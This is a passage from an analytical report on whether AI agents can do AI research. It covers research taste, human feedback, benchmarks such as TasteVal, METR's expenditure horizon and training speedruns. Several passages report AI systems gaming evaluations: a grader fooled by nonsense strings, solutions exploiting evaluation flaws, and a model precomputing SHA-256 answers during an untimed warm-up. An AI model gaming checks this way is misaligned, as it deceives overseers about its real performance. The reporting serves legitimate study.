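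Other tests suggest that models are worse at judging research when citations are not the standard or the models have no special training. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between paired AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. If its errors were random, a judge with 60% accuracy would reduce the average training signal to a fifth of its true strength. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, found that near-frontier models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, though its creators suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of taste.

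### Comparing proposals with later papers

A developer could instead reward an agent for proposing ideas that researchers later publish. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models do this without training them for it. They collected the literature in four areas of AI and computing up to the end of 2025, and had agents based on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from it. They compared the proposals with papers published between January and August 2026.

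For each 2026 paper, a judge model checked whether similar proposals shared its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer matches counted for more. By this measure, human papers covered 11 to 14% of one another's ideas. The proposals reached about 18% of that level. They did somewhat better on the literature they cited, at 26%.

The agents often chose the same problems as researchers but rarely the same approaches. In one case, a human paper and an agent's proposal both addressed the delay in loading parts of a large model from memory. The researchers trained the model to reuse parts that were already loaded, while the agent left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. The difference remained even when the agents wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

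The human researchers had one advantage in the comparison, because they could read other work from 2026 and the agents could not. None of the six models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger models may do better.

A proposal with no human counterpart could be a good idea that researchers have overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which.

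| Average score (0–100) | 2026 papers | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is probably true on average, but reviewers in 1990 might have given deep networks a low score for expected success too. The study's reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so they could often guess the source. Survivorship bias also favours the human papers, since the proposals had not been through any selection.

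Matching human ideas would be a poor reward. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest overall rating (22.5). DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest rating (46.9) but matched far fewer ideas.

### What popularity fails to measure

Citations depend on how many people work on a topic as well as how much an idea helps them. A minor trick that 5% of 2,000 teams adopt could earn 100 citations, while a result that transforms a field of 20 teams might earn 20. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly preferred a paper on a general training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly because the topic had broader appeal. Rewarding an agent with this judge would encourage it to work on crowded topics, where an additional researcher may add the least.

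Citations also don't show what would have happened without the paper. If three teams are about to publish the same idea, the first to publish may receive most of the citations even though it brought the discovery forward by only a few weeks. A careful negative result could save other teams thousands of GPU-hours and receive few citations, because the experiments it prevented never become papers that could cite it.

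Practical use can also follow a different course from academic attention. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated Ke and colleagues' B for 852,919 papers, once with citations from other papers and once with citations from patents. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so the papers that researchers recognised late were mostly not the ones that inventors recognised late. The gap could be even wider in AI companies, which can use a published method in a commercial model without reporting that it worked.

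## Do human researchers show that research skill can be learned from little feedback?

Human researchers develop judgement without a model that predicts citations. A doctoral student may finish only a few projects, wait months for feedback on each, and still become a good researcher. The human existence argument is that sparse reward cannot be a fundamental barrier to training research agents, because people learn to do research despite it.

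Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a broader version of the argument in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Patel. People learn from far fewer examples than models do, often without a checkable reward, and he takes this as proof that a machine could do the same. His one reservation is that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

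### How much feedback a doctorate provides

Suppose a student works 48 weeks a year for five years. She writes five papers and submits each one twice. She runs ten experiments a week and spends an hour a week with her adviser, who speaks about 4,000 words in that time. The table uses 3 bits per word, which is Ord's rough figure for a token in pre-training.

| What counts as feedback | Amount in five years | Information, roughly |
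|---|---|---|
| Decisions on papers | 10 | At most 10 bits |
| Experiments that work or fail | 2,400 | At most 2,400 bits |
| The adviser's remarks | 960,000 words | 2.9 million bits |
| Everything she reads and hears at work | 19 million words | 58 million bits |

The last row assumes a 40-hour week and 2,000 words an hour, a figure from Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). This row overstates her feedback, since most of what she reads has nothing to do with her own decisions, but counting only the decisions on her papers understates it. If 1% of the adviser's remarks concern a choice she has made, those remarks contain about 29,000 bits, nearly 3,000 times as much as the decisions on her papers, so a handful of projects can provide a lot of feedback.

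An agent trained on pass-or-fail scores gets at most 800 bits from an update of 800 attempts. By this count, the student's 2,400 experiments give her as much feedback as three updates, which is still very efficient, because developers often train for hundreds. But she also learns from reading the logs, which the count leaves out. An agent reads them too, and may use them to repair its program, but GRPO uses only the final score to decide which tokens to make more probable.

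Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). He argues that a person would never make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and that after an attempt they would work out which parts had gone well. So some of the human advantage comes from how much a person learns from each experiment.

### Twenty years of preparation

The student also started her doctorate after two decades of general learning. If that learning explains most of her progress, an AI with broad enough training should also need only a few projects to learn research.

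But people also get that general education from far less data than models do. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as much text as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion sees a million times as much. People are therefore far more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less data to reach a given level of skill. Counting sight and sound would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel doubts that this extra data explains the difference, because people who are blind or deaf from birth develop the same general intelligence.

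A larger model needs less data to reach the same loss, but size alone is unlikely to close the gap. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 has the form

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute optimally between the two, αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. An infinitely large model would make the parameter term zero, so the data term could grow to fill its place. The developer could then reduce the data by a factor of

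(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. The human advantage is at least in the thousands. However, the formula describes one way of training, and a different learning algorithm could follow a different curve.

The student's education also seems to carry over to new problems better than a model's training does. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. This is only an analogy, but it fits the weak transfer that researchers have often found when training agents on narrow tasks.

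### Mentors and self-assessment

An adviser who says "your baseline needs a lower learning rate" identifies both the mistake and the remedy, whereas a researcher whose paper is rejected may learn neither. Microsoft draws the same contrast in describing Experiential Reinforcement Learning, which adds a reflection step to training.

If mentoring is the main reason people learn research so quickly, cost would be a small obstacle for AI companies. The student received 240 hours of her adviser's time. A company could provide a thousand times as much by employing about 125 researchers for a year, and every copy of the model would share the lessons. The difficulty is getting a model to retain what it learns from a conversation.

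Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) describes one method, on-policy self-distillation. A teacher copy of the model has the whole session in its context, including the adviser's remarks. A student copy attempts the work without that record, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's by minimising

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | xₜ) ‖ π(· | c, xₜ) )

Here xₜ is the text so far, c is the record of the session, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the example, the student copy would learn to choose a lower learning rate without a reminder. The method needs no verifier and provides a training signal at every token. But if the teacher copy misinterpreted the adviser, the student copy will learn the same mistake.

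People also learn when nobody is advising them. A researcher usually expects some result before running an experiment. If she gave an outcome a probability p and it happens, her surprise is −log₂ p bits, or 4.3 bits for an outcome she thought had a 5% chance. She may also have expectations about the speed of the run and the shape of the loss curve, so one experiment can correct several beliefs. Developers can train models this way too, as Ko and colleagues did with program outputs. This improves a model's predictions, but it doesn't directly teach the model which results are worth having.

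That requires a researcher to have some sense of whether the work is going well. Sutskever compares her to a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without being scored, because he can tell immediately how badly he is driving. In machine learning terms, the teenager has a value function. Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of the human value function. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Yet he told Patel that a value function only makes reinforcement learning faster, and that poor generalisation is the more fundamental problem.

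A model's judgement of its own work is also easier to fool. Karpathy described to Patel a case in which a language model graded solutions to mathematics problems during training. The scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge had never seen and rated as certainly correct. He thinks developers can train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. Goel and colleagues' planner improved for about 100 updates before it began to exploit its grader, so the limit is higher for some tasks. Human researchers also misjudge their own work, especially when they are attached to an idea, but their judgement seems to stay useful for years, whereas a fixed judge model often becomes unreliable within one training run.

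### Learning that lasts

The student starts her fifth project with what she learned from the first four, whereas most agents start it with the same parameters they had for the first. A system that keeps gaining lasting knowledge and skills while it is in use is said to learn continually. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* is a note by a developer who regularly tests models by asking them to reproduce an old paper. It lists learning across several experiments among the abilities that real automated research requires but this simple test does not measure.

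The simplest substitute is to keep earlier work in the model's context, or to have the model write notes. Models can learn quickly from their context, but storing it takes a lot of memory. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, while its parameters take up about 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on. At one token per word, a year of what the student reads and hears would take more than a terabyte. Newer designs compress this memory, so its size may not be the lasting obstacle.

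Sceptics doubt that any amount of context would be enough. In one thought experiment, a developer removes everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context. They predict that the model could not extend the field. Studying the books for months would change a person's brain until matrices felt familiar, and she could then learn about eigenvectors. The model's parameters would stay fixed, so it would have to process all the unfamiliar concepts afresh each time it produced a token.

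Defenders of the current approach reply that a model can write itself a simple explanation of matrices and build on it in later steps. They also point out that much AI research uses concepts already in the training data, so an agent may not need to master a new field. The linear algebra experiment would be informative, but nobody seems to have run it.

Developers can already update a model's parameters while it is in use. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of the code editor Cursor, whose autocomplete model learns from over 400 million requests a day. All of those requests train the model on one task, predicting which edits users will accept. A research project offers much less data, and what it teaches may apply to few other projects. Some researchers therefore think that companies avoid continual updates because the gains are small relative to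 the effort, and that sample efficiency and reliable self-checking are the more important weaknesses. They expect both to improve gradually. Others object that an agent without lasting memory would waste much of a long project relearning what it had already discovered.

Another risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in that claim.

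A learner could also practise in simulation. Patel says that EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. But EfficientZero simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in the real one, so whether it is more sample-efficient than the person depends on whether the simulated games count. A research agent could rehearse experiments in the same way, but it would need a simulator that accurately predicts the results of experiments nobody has run.

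### Evolution and selection

Perhaps people need little feedback because evolution did most of the learning for them. Karpathy told Patel that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, and he described pre-training as a crude replacement for evolution.

However, the genome is too small to contain much finished knowledge. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. (A better figure is 0.75 gigabytes, since each of the genome's 3 billion letters needs only two bits.) Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people specific help with vision and movement, but he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people may simply have a better learning algorithm. Research could still draw on much older abilities,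 such as curiosity and reasoning about causes, so the recency of programming doesn't rule out that evolution gave people specific help with research.

This explanation is the least convenient for AI companies, because they would have to discover the algorithm. Sutskever told Patel that he expects it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. Such an algorithm would probably be useful well beyond the tasks it was developed on. The research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned to play both games well.

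People who make the existence argument also tend to use successful researchers as examples. Suppose that 100 students differ in ability and learn nothing from their doctorates. If their abilities follow a normal distribution, the best student will still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, by the same arithmetic as the winner's curse. Someone looking only at her would wrongly conclude that five projects had taught her a great deal.

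Conviction is especially hard to judge from success stories. Sutskever says a "top-down belief" about how AI should work sustains him when an experiment contradicts him, because a bug may have caused the result. He bases that belief on beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain, and he has been right about several of the field's most important ideas. Other researchers have wasted years on beliefs they held just as firmly, but interviewers rarely ask them about their taste.

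Selection means that the average student may learn less from five projects than the argument assumes. It doesn't refute the argument, because successful researchers exist and somehow acquired their skill. Developers can use selection too, and more effectively than a university can, because they can copy the best model as often as they like. But they need candidates that differ and a reliable way to find the best one, which again requires a verifier of research. Sutskever thinks today's models are so alike because they all pre-train on much the same data.

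### What the argument establishes

Human researchers show that some physical system can learn research from a few projects, a few thousand experiments and a lot of conversation, but not that GRPO can train a model to do research from a final score. Their example refutes the claim that sparse reward makes research skill unlearnable. It provides little evidence about when AI companies will find a method that works, because that depends on whether AI agents lack good mentoring or a learning algorithm, and a shortage of mentoring would be much easier to fix.

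Companies may not have to match human efficiency either. A company can train a model on every public program, far more than a student could read, and this is worthwhile because it trains the model once and can then use it in billions of sessions. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* adds that brute force works only when a task is "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt identical copies of it in parallel. Short experiments on small models are grindable, but a five-year research programme isn't, because nobody can restart it a thousand times with one decision changed.

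Forethought expects AI to match human researchers' overall output while still learning less efficiently than they do, because AI systems will be faster, more numerous and will have read more. Much of their early ability would depend on the vast amount people have written about current methods. Once the systems invented a new method, they would have no tutorials or public code to learn it from, and might understand it less well than a person would. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it. The size of the slowdown is a guess, but sample efficiency could matter more after automation begins than before for this reason.

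### Could taste come from general training?

A more optimistic reply is that models may gain research taste without learning it from research projects, by reading widely and solving many other kinds of problem, just as a well-educated newcomer can sometimes spot a weak experiment. Newer models do score higher on some measures of taste, but the scores can't show where the taste came from. Companies rarely publish what they train on, and Sutskever told Patel that they often model their training tasks on the tests they want to do well on. Forethought also notes that little existing data demonstrates good taste and that skill gained through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer poorly.

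A company could test the by-product theory by training two versions of a model, identical except that only one practises research tasks. Both would then be shown pairs of proposed projects, whose results came out after training, and pick the better project in each pair. If the version without practice improved on earlier models about as much as the other did, general training would be the likely cause. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 350 pairs per version, nearly four times the 92 in the *TASTE* benchmark.

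Good taste at the start of a project is different from the ability to improve through experience. To measure improvement, the company could invent a technique that appears nowhere in the training data and give agents and new doctoral students five projects each on it, with the same advice and computing resources. Experts who didn't know who had done the work would compare each researcher's first project with the fifth. If the agents started ahead but only the students improved, the agents would have gained taste from general training but not the human ability to learn from a few projects.

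## How well do agents do on research tasks that come with a score?

Agents now do very well on many automatically checked tasks in mathematics and coding. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. In Epoch AI's coding benchmark MirrorCode, agents must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, and their versions must match the original's output exactly on every test. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, though no model had rebuilt any of the largest programs. Some problems remain hard even with an automatic check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems and a proof checker, and the best system solved 3%.

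Machine learning research can come with a score too, if somebody chooses the problem and the metric in advance.

### Separating judgement from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results when they don't have to write the code. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports what happened. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score come mostly from the Researcher's decisions. Two other models check the messages to stop the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from suggesting what to try next.

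The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret to stop models from learning the solutions in training, but they published a similar task that is not in the benchmark. In that task, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in each language. The pool contains over 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score. The Researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the scarce Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the rest.

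Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU and 120 hours in total. The Researcher can see its scores on a validation set, but a hidden test set determines the final result. Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the tasks with the same Coder and budgets. They had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

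### Measuring judgement in compute

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

m = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the lower of the two final scores. C is the number of GPU-hours the stronger attempt took to first reach s, and the full 40 hours for the weaker attempt. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

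A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same GPU. This differs from getting the same result with half as many GPUs, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before choosing the next.

This comparison doesn't work for models far from the experts' level. Once a model passes the experts' best score, for example, an even higher final score doesn't change its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result. If Opus 5 has a multiplier of 1.3 and a new model needs half as much compute as Opus 5, the new model has a multiplier of 2.6. The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5 and the experts is the same at every score, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

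### Faster results, slightly better results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, giving each six attempts per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also did better than the experts on average, but their intervals include 1. The intervals are wide mostly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's cost $9,123.

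The multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores, measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a naive solution, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The two rates can differ this much because the last improvements take the most compute. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of her final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 5%. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a result about 5% better doubles the multiplier. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% above the experts'. The three-month doubling describes how quickly agents are becoming more efficient at reaching a given result, not how quickly their results improve.

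The comparison sets the models' average attempt against the best expert attempt, which favours the experts, but the need to describe each experiment in writing may favour the models. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per expert attempt used as a baseline, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and most of the experts' rejected proposals had left out details. Rejections used no GPU time, though, so they probably did little harm. Dividing the work didn't seem to hold back the models either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with a separate Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

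The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This probably did little harm on tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn had designed to have low noise, but it would do more harm where seed noise is as large as the gains.

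Models were only moderately good at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn showed them a proposed experiment and the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked for the next score. Predicting no change in the score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about 2030. Because this progress is slow, better prediction is unlikely to be the main reason compute multipliers are rising so quickly.

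Making models think more while experiments run may help. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often used the time to make numerical predictions of the results and decide when it would stop a failing run. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

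### Hiding the score

The Researcher could normally check its validation score after any experiment that produced a model or other result to submit. Real research often lacks such a measure, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without it. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and they removed its access to the validation set.

| | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without the score | Share kept (95% interval) |
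|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier for both models, but neither drop was statistically significant. Because there were only four tasks, Opus 5's true loss of efficiency could be anywhere from zero to four-fifths.

If the multiplier doubles every three months, losing half of it sets an agent back three months. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 5 implies a setback of only about seven months. That is a short delay if the lack of a score is supposed to be the main obstacle to automated research. The two models kept similar shares of the multiplier, so these results don't suggest that newer models depend less on a visible score.

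However, these tasks were much easier to do without a score than most research would be. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately included enough information in the instructions that success would not depend on luck. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. A researcher choosing which question to study can't download a dataset to test the choice. The experiments also remained short and cheap.

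The experts had the score in every attempt, so the lower multipliers come from comparing agents without a score to experts with one. The experts might have lost as much efficiency, or more, without the score.

The test also measures how agents use a score while they work, not how much they need one in training. Opus 5 may have learned to build good tests by practising on thousands of tasks with automatic checks. Its result is evidence that such skills carry over when the score is removed from a familiar kind of task, but training an agent on work that has never had a score is a different problem.

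Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks are unusually easy to verify. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, everything runs on one GPU, and the problem is already chosen. If agents improve more slowly at choosing problems, the three-month doubling overstates their progress in research taste, and forecasts based on it would give dates that are too early.

### Comparing agents and people at equal cost

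Agents have long been strongest on short tasks. In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

In July 2026, METR turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones. The budget includes wages, tokens and the computing for experiments, so an agent can't gain an advantage by running a huge number of experiments for free.

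METR applied the measure to the main nanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000.

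For $3,000, a person would be expected to make the program 1.2% faster, which saves about one second. So even the best agents were worth the cost only for roughly the first second of improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent records were only noise, and the gains disappeared when METR retested their training recipes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR estimates that the speedrun's maintainers would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

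The cost of human work is very uncertain because METR based it on two interviews and a language model's estimates of the effort behind past records. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. METR suspects that a better set-up would use fewer experiments, but doubts that this would increase the largest speed-up an agent could find.

Opus 5.5 did much better by this standard on TasteVal. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against cost, it consistently scored better than the experts for less money. Its curve never crossed theirs, so there was no expenditure horizon to measure. Opus 5.5 is newer than the agents METR tested, but the problems also differ. TasteVal's tasks were new, while speedrun contributors had set 78 records before METR's agents started.

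### Several days on one training recipe

Prime Intellect's speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. For an August 2026 study, Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times, with eight GPUs per run. The longest run lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result was a claimed record of 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps needed by its best recipe | Share of the gap to the human record |
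|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about 24 hours, so these results are from selected runs. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at that point, or 8% of the gap. The order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could therefore easily be due to luck, but Fable 5's lead is probably too large to be.

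Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the models differed more in how they tested them. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful normalisation method because of bugs in its own code. The stronger agents went back to failed ideas whenever the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already tested under an older recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

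Some agents also built small simulations to avoid expensive training runs. Kimi K3 used one to search for better coefficients for a calculation inside the Muon optimizer. The new coefficients came much closer to the theoretical ideal in the simulation, but they raised the loss from 3.287 to 3.289 in real training. Without a real loss to check against, an agent would have kept them because of the simulation result.

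Fable 5's 82% is hard to compare with the one-second gains in METR's test because the agents started from very different points. Prime Intellect's agents began well behind the human record, and their best recipes combined techniques similar to published ones. METR's agents began at a record, so they had to find improvements that previous contributors had missed. The results also come from different models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two that made real progress in METR's test, closed 39% and 8% of the gap in Prime Intellect's study.

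Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an open-source program from March 2026, uses the same approach with much shorter experiments. An agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. After about two days, Karpathy's agent had found around 20 improvements to a recipe he had already tuned by hand. With these changes, training a larger model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, took 1.80 hours, down from 2.02. The gains from the small experiments therefore held at a larger size, though only at twice the number of layers.

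### Few new methods

Agents working on scored tasks have produced many improvements but almost no new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 submissions into four classes. A submission was "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published parts, "modified" if it changed the structure of a part, and "invented" if it had a structural part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was labeled "invented", and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. If 1% of submissions had been inventions, the chance of finding none in 540 would be less than 1%, assuming the labels were correct.

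None of the experts' submissions was invented either. About 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. There were only about two dozen expert attempts, so invention could still be more common among experts than among models. But the result suggests that 40 GPU-hours on a fixed problem leave little room or need for invention by either group.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on a wider range of problems, with 36 tasks that included developing models, speeding up software and solving puzzles. Each task took 2 to 12 hours, and each model made three attempts. A language model classified the best solution from each model on each task, and the researchers checked every one it labelled new. Only 3 of the 252 solutions used a new approach, while 16 exploited a flaw in the evaluation. The three new approaches came from models at different levels of the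 ranking, and none from the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.7. In one of them, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how objects were moving and shifting the pixels accordingly. The parts were familiar, but using them this way did not follow from the standard approaches to that task.

The exploits were more common in Li and colleagues' tests than in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn audited the leading models' final submissions and found none. Jaffe and Sherburn believe that careful instructions and task design helped. Li and colleagues tested older models, which may also explain part of the difference.

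Reliability varied more between models than peak ability did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest and weakest models' average scores were 0.237 apart, but their best-of-three scores were only 0.122 apart. Li and colleagues also measured how often a change produced a working program, how well an agent kept its gains, and how well it recovered from setbacks. On the model development tasks, agents scored highest on producing working programs (0.985) and lowest on keeping their gains (0.743). The winner's curse could explain part of the low score for keeping gains, since a lucky best result is hard to match.

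Li and colleagues then tested whether agents learn from earlier tasks. Each model wrote down lessons from a task it had solved and used them on other tasks of the same kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most. Its lessons were to check its work and undo harmful changes, and its attempts that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to cheat more effectively. On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation in cryptography, it computed the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored copy once timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the calculation was no faster. Reinforcement learning on that score would have rewarded this lesson far more than any of DeepSeek's.

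## How well do agents do when research has no ready score?

When a task has no score, an agent has to decide what would count as a good answer and whether it has found one. Hiding the score in TasteVal roughly halved the models' compute efficiency, but Jaffe and Sherburn had still fixed the goal and could grade every submission. Open research rarely has a fixed goal that results can be graded against. Researchers have tested agents on open research by asking experts to grade whole projects and by challenging agents to match a published invention. AI companies also measure how agents do in the companies' everyday research.

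### Giving agents the question of an unpublished paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduce shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's original authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

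The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether developers can split a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The goal was an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate. The alarm has to work without the correct answers for the new data and ignore harmless changes in the data.

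The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate GPU budget, and full internet access. It could send drafts to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the research engineering themselves, but the original authors clearly rejected both papers. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, though 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the runs that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

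| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1–6) | 2 | 1 |
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Share of model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References (original paper in brackets) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |

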